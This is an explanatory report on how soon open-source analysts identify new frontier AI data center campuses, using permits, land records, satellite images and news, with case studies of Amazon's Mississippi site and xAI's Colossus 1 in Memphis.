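# How quickly open-source analysts detect the construction of new frontier AI data centers

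## What counts as detecting a new AI data center, and when does the clock start?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization with a free public database of these sites, treats buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), have the same hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Since a site can have one hall or many, "AI campus" is a clearer name. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is one of the largest. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,037 megawatts, about enough power for a city like San Diego. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

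Companies publish little about where they are building AI data centers or how far construction has progressed. Investors and chip suppliers want to know who will have capacity and when, neighbors worry about exhaust and noise, and researchers try to estimate how much computing power each AI company will have. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as one means of checking future international agreements on AI. A treaty limiting AI development would do little good if a party could build a campus and switch it on before anyone noticed. So it matters how soon outsiders notice a new campus, and how long they then have before its chips run.

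A few organizations do this work, either publicly or commercially. Epoch AI's database held 13 American sites when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) came out. It now holds 96, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they account for about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities, to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors. Cleanview, also commercial, tracks 4,649 data centers on 1,567 campuses in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, contributed a study of two sites. Its author had earlier worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on it.

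No list is complete, and trackers disagree about how much is under construction. Sightline Climate, another data firm, estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to come online in the United States in 2026 were being built. SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing product, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for themselves.

### What each stage of a build leaves behind

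A data center campus begins with a land purchase. Deeds and rezoning requests are filed with the county well before construction starts, so SemiAnalysis checks property records. But a deed may show only that someone is assembling land, because the buyer's name can hide the company behind the purchase. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions Wildcat LLC, a holding company that Meta used.

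Permits are, or at least were, the next evidence to appear. Nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for power cuts, and those generators normally need an air permit. The permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, according to Epoch AI, and the application often includes blueprints, an address, the number of planned buildings and the owner. Total generator capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power, but it is less reliable at the largest campuses, where backup capacity increasingly falls well short of what the site can draw.

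I say "used to" only in the sense that American regulators have been loosening the order.

A developer can put up a building shell before it has an air permit. The rules as written bar foundations and other permanent works for a pollution source until the developer has the permit, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has interpreted "source" to include whatever is needed to accommodate it. But EPA guidance from September 2025 lets developers build foundations, structural steel and outer walls first, as long as they wait to install the polluting equipment itself, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) would add a similar rule to the regulations, and National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?*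 (2026) still listed it as a proposal this autumn. Virginia issued its own guidance in January 2026 for the smaller permits that cover backup generators, Truthout reported.

Some permits also attract little notice. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that dozens of Texas data centers, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, had built large power sources with little or no public notice, some by first getting "minor" air permits. In the summer of 2026, EPA proposed to stop requiring states to announce minor permits and take comments on them. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Marketplace, in *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), that many "minor" sources are major industrial facilities that accepted emission limits to qualify. EPA replied that states could choose their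 own process.

Land clearing is the first stage of construction visible in satellite images. Free images with ten-meter pixels are available roughly every three days, clouds permitting, so analysts can date the clearing fairly closely but cannot tell what is being built. Foundations, steel, roof and cladding follow in that order. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that foundations may even reveal the planned rows of server racks, which the roof later hides. Once roofed, a data hall is hard to tell from a warehouse, since both look like large pale boxes from above.

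The equipment that distinguishes an AI data center from an ordinary one is installed late in construction. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the heat has to go outdoors. Rectangular cooling units with fans appear beside the hall or on its roof, along with backup generators by the walls and a substation nearby. In the United States a substation is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables on it; in China it is often inside a building. Epoch AI relies on the combination of all three features, but even that fails at Amazon's standard halls, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. An analyst who has only images can therefore spot a site early but can't be sure it is an AI data center until late in construction. A mention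 in a permit or local newspaper lets her identify it while the ground is still bare.

First operation is the hardest stage to detect because little changes outside once the equipment is in place. Analysts have to rely on utility data, company statements, heat and small clues. At Abilene in March 2026, Epoch AI judged that two finished-looking buildings might still be ramping up, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside neighboring buildings. For *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over a partly completed campus in Vineland, New Jersey, and found at least 45 of its 62 generators running, none of them with a permit. Running generators are good evidence that the site was using electricity, but weaker evidence that AI chips were using it.

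### A sign, an identification and a name

A claim that outsiders "spotted" a campus in a given month can refer to any of three events. The first is when a sign of the site enters a record, such as a deed, a permit file or an archive of satellite images. The second is identification, when someone states publicly that a particular place is, or will be, a large AI data center. The third is attribution, when someone states publicly which company will own or use it.

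A long time can pass between the sign and the identification. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers* reports that the public comment period on an Amazon data center in Gilroy, California, ended two years before construction began, and that many residents still did not know about the project when work started. According to Cleanview, the records are also scattered across obscure county permit dashboards, in hundreds of counties that nobody could check by hand. The sign is therefore a poor test of detection, since an analyst who already knows where a campus is can nearly always go back and find the deed.

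Identification has a different weakness, because it counts only what people say in public. Cleanview tells customers it tracks unannounced projects, and SemiAnalysis claims to measure sites "long before" their announcement. These are sales claims and are hard to check from outside. If they are right, the public date gives only an upper limit on how long outsiders took to work out what a site was.

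Attribution often comes last, and it can happen in stages. Cleanview found 312 pages about Stargate Abilene in a Texas permit database under the name Longhorn Data Center, a name that reveals the building's purpose but not its tenant. For Vantage's Frontier campus, also in Texas, the developer's name became public first. According to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas*, reports emerged in July that Vantage was pursuing a large campus somewhere in the state, the company unveiled the site in August, and the link to Oracle and OpenAI became official in October. Epoch AI records the owner of the chips and the AI lab that uses them separately, with a confidence rating for each. It lists an owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71.

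### "Groundbreaking" and "operational"

Neither "detecting" nor "start" has a fixed meaning. The Federation of American Scientists calls "breaking ground" subjective, and its study of a campus in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, illustrates the problem. The builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed soil. But an image from May 3, 165 days before the announcement, already shows two fenced construction yards. American air-pollution law uses its own term, "begin actual construction", and under EPA's proposal a developer could finish a building's shell without having legally begun construction.

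First visible clearing is a better starting point because anyone with the images can check it. Epoch AI uses a similar rule, dating "construction kickoff" to the start of visible clearing or construction, according to satellite images or local permits. When a company moves into an existing building, there may be no clearing, so the starting point is the first conversion work. That work may be visible from above only when cooling and power equipment arrives outside.

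"Operational" is an even looser term. Epoch AI notes that some companies use it for the day a site first draws operating power and others for the day the first computing clusters come online. Announced dates and their wording also change. Khazna first promised that Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April 2025 that an "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026. That April it also reported that the steel structures were finished, but the Federation of American Scientists judged from images that they were only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

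Epoch AI dates a site's "first operational" milestone to the first indication of live electrical load or operation, which it infers from official documents or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. Without more direct evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it pushes the date back until there is evidence of both. Unless other evidence shows that operation began earlier, this default could date a fast builder's site much too late. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days from start to finish, which is less time than the default allows for the work after the roof is complete.

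The milestone also marks when the first part of a campus starts running, which may be long before the rest does. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus to open its first phase in March 2026 but not to be fully operational until September 2027.

### Lag and warning time

Three intervals follow from these dates. The detection lag, L, is the number of days from the start of works to identification. The build time, B, is the number of days from the start of works to first operation, the first evidence that AI chips at the site are powered and working. The warning time, W, is what remains:

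W = B − L

If W is negative, the site was running before anyone publicly identified it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gets the air permit for a campus 90 days before clearing starts. On day 120 after clearing starts, a local newspaper reports that the site will be a large AI data center. The utility connects the power on day 330, and the chips start running on day 360.

| Starting event | L (days) | B from the same event (days) | W (days) |
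|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | 210 | 450 | 240 |
| Clearing | 120 | 360 | 240 |
| Power connection | −210 | 30 | 240 |

Depending on the row, outsiders were seven months late, four months late or seven months early, and all three descriptions are accurate. The warning time is 240 days in every row, because it depends only on the dates of the newspaper report and the chips starting. Calculating it with a lag and a build time from different rows gives the wrong answer. For example, subtracting the 210-day lag, measured from the permit, from the 360-day build time, measured from clearing, gives 150 days, which is 90 too few.

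Now suppose that nobody outside the company saw the chips start, and that the roof was complete on day 210. Adding the default 150 days puts the start of operation at day 360, which gives a warning time of 240 days. If the company actually fitted out the hall in 90 days, the chips were running on day 300 and the warning time was 180 days. The detection lag, L, is still 120 days because it does not depend on when the site began to run. For real sites, L is more certain than the warning time because newspaper reports are dated and frequent images can narrow down when the land was cleared, while the date of first operation may depend on an assumption about how long the unseen work inside the building took.

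## How do open-source analysts first learn of a new site?

Open-source analysts mostly learn of a new site by reading about it. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, other trackers' databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of AI computing clusters. OpenAI's Abilene campus was already on that list. Another tracker, Aterio, had reported a campus called Goodnight, and the New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Others had published all three sites first, so the date Epoch AI adds a site to its database can't be used as the date of identification, which may be months or years earlier.

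The first report may give only a city or county. Epoch AI's researchers then search the area by eye in Google Earth and free Sentinel-2 satellite images, sometimes looking for buildings that resemble the company's earlier ones. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for documents, and often find a permit with a more precise address. Once they have the location, they use older images to date the land clearing and the completion of each roof, so they can tell when construction started even if nobody was watching the site at the time.

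Cleanview built its first list of more than 500 planned American data centers from documents, which took three people most of a summer. They went through hundreds of environmental permit files, mainly looking for backup generators. One project in a permit file could lead to 20 more on the developer's website, because some developers advertise their plans to attract tenants. Publicly traded companies often gave the exact capacity and timing of each phase in investor presentations and securities filings. Whenever the team found a project, it searched for others in the same city or county, and often found a story by a local journalist who had attended a rezoning meeting.

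SemiAnalysis uses a similar mix of methods. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, it also uses public records requests and data on power usage, and has software to speed up its checks of satellite images. With all these methods, one find tends to lead to the next, so analysts can probably find a site more easily if it is near other data centers or its developer has a public record than if it is an isolated campus from an unknown developer.

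### What becomes public, and when

The timings below are typical of the United States, though any of them can slip.

| Channel | Usual timing | What an analyst can learn | What stays hidden behind a shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land records | Before clearing | Place and acreage | The real buyer, and often the purpose |
| Utility filings | Often before clearing | Size of the expected load, sometimes only for a whole region | The customer |
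| Local meetings | Before clearing, but after months of private talks | Place, purpose and rough size | The owner and tenant |
| Air permits | Before permanent works, or now sometimes after the shell is up | Generators, address, number of buildings | The owner and tenant |
| Company statements | When it suits the company | Owner, cost, planned capacity | Sometimes the tenant |
| Satellite images | From clearing onward | Dates and layout, later the equipment | Images carry no names in any case |

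The electric utility usually hears about a campus long before the public does. Starner's *Amazon Delivers Record Package to Mississippi* quotes the chief executive of Entergy Mississippi recalling that Amazon called in the spring of 2023 to ask for help with two very large data centers. The public heard about them the following January. Weise and Metz's *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reports that in Indiana, a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power suggested that Amazon tour the farmland near New Carlisle. More than a dozen employees had visited by the end of May 2023, and Amazon owned the land by early 2024.

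Outsiders have no access to those conversations, and a utility may give its regulators only a total for forecast demand. American Electric Power forecast that its peak load in Indiana would rise from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts by about 2030, with Amazon's campus accounting for about half of the growth. An analyst could tell from the total that something enormous was coming, but not where. Cleanview, which also tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects, notes that data centers have no downloadable public queue.

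Water permits can be more specific. One application at New Carlisle was for permission to pump 2.2 million gallons an hour out of the wet ground for 730 days, which gives some idea of the scale of the works and how long Amazon expected to dig.

Projects often first become public through local government, and developers use nondisclosure agreements to delay this. In Farmington, Minnesota, five city officials signed one with the developer Tract in October 2023, more than six months before residents learned of the plan, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn't get answers about a proposed data center* (2025).

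*In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) uses public records to show how long a deal near Boyce, a town of 1,000 people, was kept secret. The developer, Applied Digital, signed nondisclosure agreements with a state agency in late 2024. Members of a local board signed theirs in January 2026 and negotiated under code names such as Project Lightning. The board approved the deal in April, at a public meeting with little discussion, and faced angry residents at a town hall in June. By late August, cranes and bulldozers were on the site. Someone who read the board's papers in April would have learned of the project a few months before someone who drove past in August, but more than a year after the state agency.

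Cleanview also cites Applied Digital as an example of openness, because one of the company's investor presentations described a North Dakota campus in detail. A company that is secretive with a town may still share details with its shareholders, so it is worth checking both local and investor sources.

### Shell companies

Saxena (2026) writes in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that developers mainly want to keep potential tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs confidential. Analysts can identify a site without any of these, although the designs would help them estimate its size. Using a shell company to buy land or sign applications mostly delays identification of the real owner.

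In July 2024 the city council of West Memphis, Arkansas, adopted a resolution on a data center that listed a company called Spark Innovations as the developer. Google did not confirm that it was behind the project until September 2025, about 14 months later, but in the meantime anyone who read the resolution could have known where the site was and what it was for. When the record is a deed that gives no purpose, an unfamiliar company name can also delay identifying the site as a data center.

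Reporters can sometimes identify the company behind a secretive project. In KCUR's *Google linked to secretive Missouri data center that spurred protests* (2025), St. Louis Public Radio compared the registered officers of several obscure companies. It found at least seven, registered in four states, that had been involved in the early stages of Google projects and shared at least one of the same two officers. One of the two men was also named as the manager of Spark Innovations in nondisclosure agreements with St. Charles, Missouri, where an unnamed company wanted to build a data center. The reporters concluded that Google appeared to be behind that project too. Google did not respond to them, so the link was an inference, though a good one. This method works only when a company reuses officers, which a more careful owner could avoid.

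### Madison County, Mississippi

Epoch AI describes one of its searches, for Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, in enough detail to follow. The tip was probably a New York Times article by Weise and Metz, since Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists among its sources a Times article on Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic. New Savanna's *Amazon's new power-hogging data center in Indiana is super-mega-giant-sized* (2025), a blog post, dates the Weise and Metz article to June 24, 2025. The article mentioned facilities in Mississippi but no county, and Epoch AI doesn't explain where it read that some were in Madison County.

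Its researchers looked at satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, which persuaded them that they had found another.

The comparison worked because Amazon repeats its designs. A company's first campus in a new style would be harder to recognize this way.

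Local reporters covered the project 17 months before the New York Times article. *Reeves to call second special session in two weeks* (Ulmer, 2024) reported that Governor Tate Reeves announced on January 23, 2024, that a "hyperscale data center" (a very large one) would be built in Canton, in Madison County, for about $10 billion. He would not name the company at a press conference the next day. Before legislators voted on incentives for the project, SuperTalk Mississippi's *Special session set for Thursday* reported that the company was likely Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Officials confirmed the name on January 25, after the incentives were approved. The Madison County Journal's *$10 billion Amazon Web Services center coming to Madison County* located both planned sites to the nearest road junction and reported that Entergy was building three new substations.

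The state's package needed a vote, so the project became public on a fixed date, even though it had a code name, Project Atlas, and Amazon expects its hosts to keep such projects confidential.

| Date | Event | Days after clearing began |
|---|---|---|
| October 2, 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| January 23, 2024 | Governor announces a hyperscale data center in Canton | 113 |
| January 25, 2024 | Officials name Amazon | 115 |
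| May 20, 2024 | Groundbreaking ceremony | 231 |
| June 23, 2025 | First five buildings operational, by Epoch AI's estimate | 630 |
| June 24, 2025 | New York Times article on Project Rainier | 631 |
| October 4, 2025 | Image confirms that the five buildings are fully equipped | 733 |

Using the governor's announcement as the date of identification, the detection lag is 113 days and the warning time is 517 days. Using the newspaper tip instead, the lag is 631 days and the warning time is −1 day. Outsiders had almost a year and a half of warning about this campus, but Epoch AI probably learned of it around when the chips started running.

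January 2024 is the better date, although Ulmer's report of the announcement doesn't mention AI. On a strict reading of "large AI data center", identification may have come as late as June 2025, when an article connected Amazon's Mississippi buildings to an AI project. But anyone looking for large concentrations of chips would surely have wanted to know more about a $10 billion data center, whatever its stated purpose.

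The date work began is also uncertain. Starner describes the location as a state "mega-site" that had benefited from a long effort to prepare land for industry before a buyer arrived, so the state, rather than Amazon, may have cleared the land in October 2023. If Amazon started work only at the groundbreaking in May 2024, the announcement came 118 days earlier. The warning time is the same either way.

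The warning time depends on when the chips began to run, which Epoch AI inferred from roofs completed five months earlier and from the installation of generators. An image from March 11, 2025 shows generators and cooling units still being installed, and by October 4 they were all in place. The warning time would be 413 days if the chips started on the first date and 620 days if they started on the second, though neither image shows whether any chips were running.

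Identifying the site's user has taken much longer than identifying its owner. Officials named Amazon within two days of the first announcement, but Epoch AI's entry, updated in July 2026, still lists Anthropic as a "speculative" user.

### The accidental finds in New Albany

Epoch AI found two other sites without a tip. Its researchers were searching images of a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

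The researchers were already looking at a well-known data center district, and "new" here means new to Epoch AI, so the finds don't prove that satellite images can reveal unannounced campuses. Cleanview reports that local news stories about New Albany led it to a public list of all the projects planned there. Either site may have been on that list before Epoch AI noticed it. Epoch AI gives no dates for the two finds or for the start of construction, so readers can't calculate a detection lag from its account.

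The finds show that the trackers' knowledge was incomplete. Epoch AI was studying a site in an area where many people were looking, and its researchers hadn't known that two of the world's largest cloud companies also had sites nearby.

### What the databases leave out

When Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, it estimated that the listed sites held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. In September 2026, it estimated that the database covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. Its later November estimate was 45%, but the confidence interval is far too wide to show whether coverage was still rising.

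Epoch AI began its project with a few American campuses and later added many more sites, some of them abroad, so the increase since 2025 doesn't mean that AI companies became easier to watch.

 A site that entered the database in 2026 may have been in the local newspaper since 2024.

A site's absence from Epoch AI's database does not show that nobody has detected it. Epoch AI prioritizes the sites with the most computing capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and with some exceptions it leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so a campus can be widely reported for a year and still be missing. The half of the world's capacity that the database does not count must include many sites that are old, small or not yet researched, and may include some that no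 outsider has noticed. Epoch AI acknowledges that a few data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or existing database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

Epoch AI's database also doesn't show how quickly outsiders found the sites it does include, because it records dated construction milestones for each site but not when anyone first identified it.

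### Why measured lags come out too short

Analysts can measure the detection lag only for sites that have been found. Sites that take longer to find are more likely to be missing when analysts calculate the average lag, so the average comes out too short.

Suppose six companies start work on six campuses on the same day, and outsiders identify them after 60, 90, 120, 150, 450 and 750 days. The true average lag is 270 days. An analyst who calculates the average after one year knows of only the first four campuses and gets 105 days. After two years she knows of five and gets 174 days. If nobody ever found the sixth campus, her average would stay at 174.

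The error makes warning times look longer than they are. If each campus takes 500 days to build, the average warning time is 395 days for the analyst's four sites but 230 days for all six. The sixth site, the kind a treaty inspector would worry about, had been running for 250 days before anyone identified it.

Some sites are discovered late. In October 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Project Rainier, by then in use, included a previously unreported location in Pennsylvania. Local people may well have known that there was a data center there, so the report could have revealed only its link to Project Rainier. Even so, a table of the project's known sites would have omitted it until then.

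Calculating detection lags only for campuses where construction began at least three years ago would help a little, because it allows time for slower discoveries. But AI campuses of this size are so new that few would qualify, and the sample would still omit any that nobody ever finds.

Anyone who overlooks the earliest public report of an individual site will overestimate its detection lag. For Madison County, the lag is 631 days if based on the New York Times article, but 113 days if based on the governor's announcement. A more thorough search of local newspapers can correct this error, but no lag can be measured for a campus that nobody has identified.

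## How soon were xAI's Memphis sites identified?

Outsiders had less than three months' warning of Colossus 1, the usual example of a fast build. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built it inside an empty Memphis factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. The public learned of the project on June 5, 2024, and Musk said it came online over Labor Day weekend. Several other dates in circulation are wrong or contradict each other.

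### Colossus 1

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, was trying to recruit xAI to the city by early March 2024. Its chief economic development officer, Gwyn Fisher, told the TV station WREG that as of March 3 xAI wanted to be running by June 1. A week later the chamber's president, Ted Townsend, pitched the city to Musk on a video call, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. xAI had leased the factory by March, according to CoStar's *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers*.

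The start date is less clear. Musk wrote that xAI finished the job in 122 days "from start to finish", but didn't say what counted as the start. Counting back from Labor Day, September 2, gives May 3. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the start nine days earlier, on April 24, when a new road appears on the site. Work inside the building could have begun even earlier without being visible from above, but probably not before xAI approached the city in March.

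| Date | Event | Days after April 24 |
|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2023 | Local newspaper reports the sale of the factory | −120 |
| March 3, 2024 | xAI is looking for a site, by Fisher's account | −52 |
| April 24 | Road added at the factory | 0 |
| May 3 | Start implied by Musk's 122 days | 9 |
| June 5 | Chamber announces the project and reporters name the factory | 42 |
| July 9 | City utility briefs the council on power and water | 76 |
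| July 23 | Utility's fact sheet describes xAI as operating | 90 |
| August 11 | 25,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate | 109 |
| September 2 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate | 131 |

The detection lag was 42 days from Epoch AI's start date, or 33 days from Musk's. If work had already begun indoors on March 3, the lag would be 94 days.

Few people knew about the project before June. Utility officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and council members told NPR that they found out the day of the announcement or the night before, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*. Musk toured the factory with Townsend on Saturday, June 1. Townsend told Calkins (2024), in *Elon Musk is great news for Memphis*, that he spent the next day with his mother and couldn't mention it to her.

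On June 5 the chamber still withheld the address, citing "global security concerns". But its press release, *Velocity Meets Potency* (Greater Memphis Chamber, 2024), mentioned a former manufacturing facility and thanked the building's owners, Phoenix Investors. *'True,' says Elon Musk* (ABC24, 2024) pointed out that Phoenix owned only a handful of properties in Memphis, one of them the Electrolux factory. The factory had been undergoing "mysterious renovations for several weeks", according to a summary of the coverage on the blog 512 Pixels. The Daily Memphian had its story, *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build 'gigafactory of compute' in Memphis* (Hardiman, 2024), online at 11:29 a.m. on June 5. It updated the story the next day and could have added the location then, but its newsletter early on June 6, *The Early Word* (Phillips, 2024), already named the plant, so the date of identification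 is off by a day at most.

Reporters worked out the address quickly, but only after the chamber announced the supercomputer. People had already noticed the renovations, and WREG described days of rumor before the announcement, so someone might have made the connection within a few more weeks. The site became public through an announcement rather than an analyst's search, so the 42 days mostly measure how long xAI and the city chose to wait.

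Public records might not have revealed the site any sooner. In Madison County, Amazon's incentives needed a vote by the legislature, but xAI asked for no tax incentives in Memphis. The Shelby County health department told NPR that it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in place for more than 364 days, so in its view xAI didn't need an air permit first. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies the city, votes on any new load above 100 megawatts. It approved xAI's on November 7, 66 days after Labor Day, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything* in the newsletter infrastructureresearch. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, issued its fact sheets only after residents protested the announcement.

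### When did the chips start?

The warning time depends on which evidence of operation one accepts.

| First operation | Evidence | Build time from April 24 | Build time from May 3 | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | MLGW's fact sheet | 90 days | 81 days | 48 days |
| August 11 | Epoch AI's estimate of the first chips | 109 days | 100 days | 67 days |
| September 2 | Musk's statement | 131 days | 122 days | 89 days |

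The July date is the weakest. It comes from MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, which describes xAI as occupying the factory and "operating", but a utility might write that about any customer that had moved in. The sheet is undated, but a letter from local environmental groups, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (Memphis coalition, 2024), gives its date as July 23. Three weeks earlier, *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August* (Surrett and Hardiman, 2024) had described construction as halfway done.

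A small start in July was possible, though. The old Electrolux substation could supply 8 megawatts immediately, according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024). At Epoch AI's ratio of 139 megawatts to 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would power fewer than 6,000 chips. The NAACP and CoStar News (2026) both put the start of operations earlier, in June 2024. This would leave a warning time of at most 25 days, but neither offers evidence that chips were running then, and June may be when the project became public.

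The September date has the opposite problem, since xAI may not have had enough electricity for all 100,000 chips. NPR found at least 18 gas generators beside the factory that month. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated that they could power 50,000 homes, which is about 75 megawatts by the conversion NPR used. MLGW planned to raise the old substation to 50 megawatts by August 1, but in 2025 it listed only 8 megawatts from that source. So the site had between 83 and 125 megawatts, less than the 139 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the computing equipment alone. Either there were more generators than NPR counted or some of the chips weren't yet running at full power.

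August 11 is probably the best guess for when operation began, which would make the warning time about 67 days. xAI had a large cluster in place by Labor Day.

Outsiders also had to estimate when the supercomputer would be ready, and their early estimates were poor. The Information, a business publication, reported on May 26, 2024, that it would be ready by August 2025. On June 17, The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) cited a source who thought it could be ready eight to 12 months sooner than expected. By mid-July, the newspaper was reporting that it would be switched on in mid-August 2024. A government relying on the first report would have thought it had over a year to respond.

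### The substation

The same newsletter claims that xAI built its own substation in 97 days, but it gives the wrong completion date, August 2024. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the council in July 2024 that xAI planned to build the new substation by 2025. In January 2025, Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty* that xAI's initial grid service was still not online. Epoch AI saw the substation's cables almost connected in March 2025, and by May 5 the site was receiving 150 megawatts, according to MLGW (2025).

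Construction might still have taken 97 days, but nobody can check without a reliable start date. The newsletter also gives 97 days for the next substation, but the evidence suggests it took longer. MLGW described it as under construction on May 5, 2025, and Epoch AI still saw work in its yard on October 19, 167 days later.

Colossus 1 therefore ran for at least six months before its main grid connection was ready. Outsiders identified the site nine to 11 months before that connection, but this figure is useless as a measure of warning because it includes the months when the site was already running.

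### Did Gridwatch see it in December 2023?

Infrastructureresearch claims that the Gridwatch dataset "first detected" Colossus on December 1, 2023. Its author's research partner built the dataset from land records, company filings, permits and utility documents. If that date is right, the detection came 187 days before the announcement and 145 days before Epoch AI's date for the start of works.

The newsletter gives only one event for that month, the sale of the factory to a holding company called Phoenix LLC, with no press release. It also claims that xAI had been building for six months by June. But the buyer was an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee company that buys, renovates and rents out old factories. *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group* (Surrett, 2023) reported the sale on December 26. Phoenix Investors (2023) issued a press release the next day, advertising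 the building as available for lease and "ready for its next manufacturer".

There is no sign that xAI was involved at that point. Fisher told WREG that the chamber had been showing the building to many companies, and she dated xAI's search to March. NewsNation reported that Musk later recalled looking for a vacant factory in good condition and finding this one. xAI remained a tenant until May 2026, when an affiliate of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's parent, bought the building from Phoenix for $185 million. Phoenix may have had a data center in mind from the start, but an outsider could not have learned that from its announcement.

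The newsletter's other examples don't help with Colossus 1. A power line easement in Mississippi and a $555 million equipment loan both date from 2025 and concern later sites. The newsletter doesn't say when a Wyoming company was registered at the same Palo Alto address as another xAI affiliate. The December 1 date looks odd because Phoenix closed the purchase within three weeks of signing the agreement, so it may not have signed by then. The dataset may have recorded "December 2023" as the first of the month.

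The newsletter, which published this account in 2026, also cites no alert or post from December 2023. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning what it was, makes the factory's sale look like the first step toward a supercomputer. In December 2023, the same evidence fitted a warehouse or another appliance maker at least as well. Two months earlier, Phoenix had announced the purchase of another, larger former Electrolux factory in St. Cloud, Minnesota. Anyone who treated the Memphis sale as a warning of an AI campus would have had to treat the St. Cloud purchase as one too, along with much of the rest of Phoenix's 75 million square feet.

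A claim counts as a detection only if it was made in a dated statement before the outcome was known. Someone found the sale as a sign of Colossus 1 only afterwards, so the identification date stays at June 5, 2024. Evaluating a detection method also requires a count of its false alarms. The newsletter reports that an AI classifier flagged 111 of 198 recent permits within five kilometers of Colossus for further review, which suggests that false alarms might be common. Gridwatch could show that its method works by publishing its current list of suspected sites, so that others can check how many become AI data centers.

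### Counting the turbines

The location of Colossus 1 was publicly known from June 2024, but outsiders didn't publish a full count of the gas turbines beside it until April 2025. Turbines matter to analysts because they roughly limit how many chips a site can run before its grid connection is ready.

The first gas turbines arrived in June 2024, and NPR counted at least 18 in September. xAI's permit application covered 15. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 in aerial photographs obtained with the help of SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for conservationists. The NAACP dates the images to March, while *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the law center's chronology, gives April 9. If the photographs were taken in March and the count was published on April 9, it appeared between 9 and 39 days after the flight.

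The delay before the flight was much longer, with about ten months between the first turbines and the full count. If xAI had only 18 turbines in mid-September, the other 17 may have been there for up to 206 days before the public heard of them. But NPR reported "at least" 18, so some of the other 17 may already have been there by then.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that the center and SouthWings flew over the site again with a thermal camera on April 24 and found 33 of the turbines giving off significant heat. Checking the mayor's claim about a known site had taken about two weeks, and the flight came the day before the county's public meeting on the permit.

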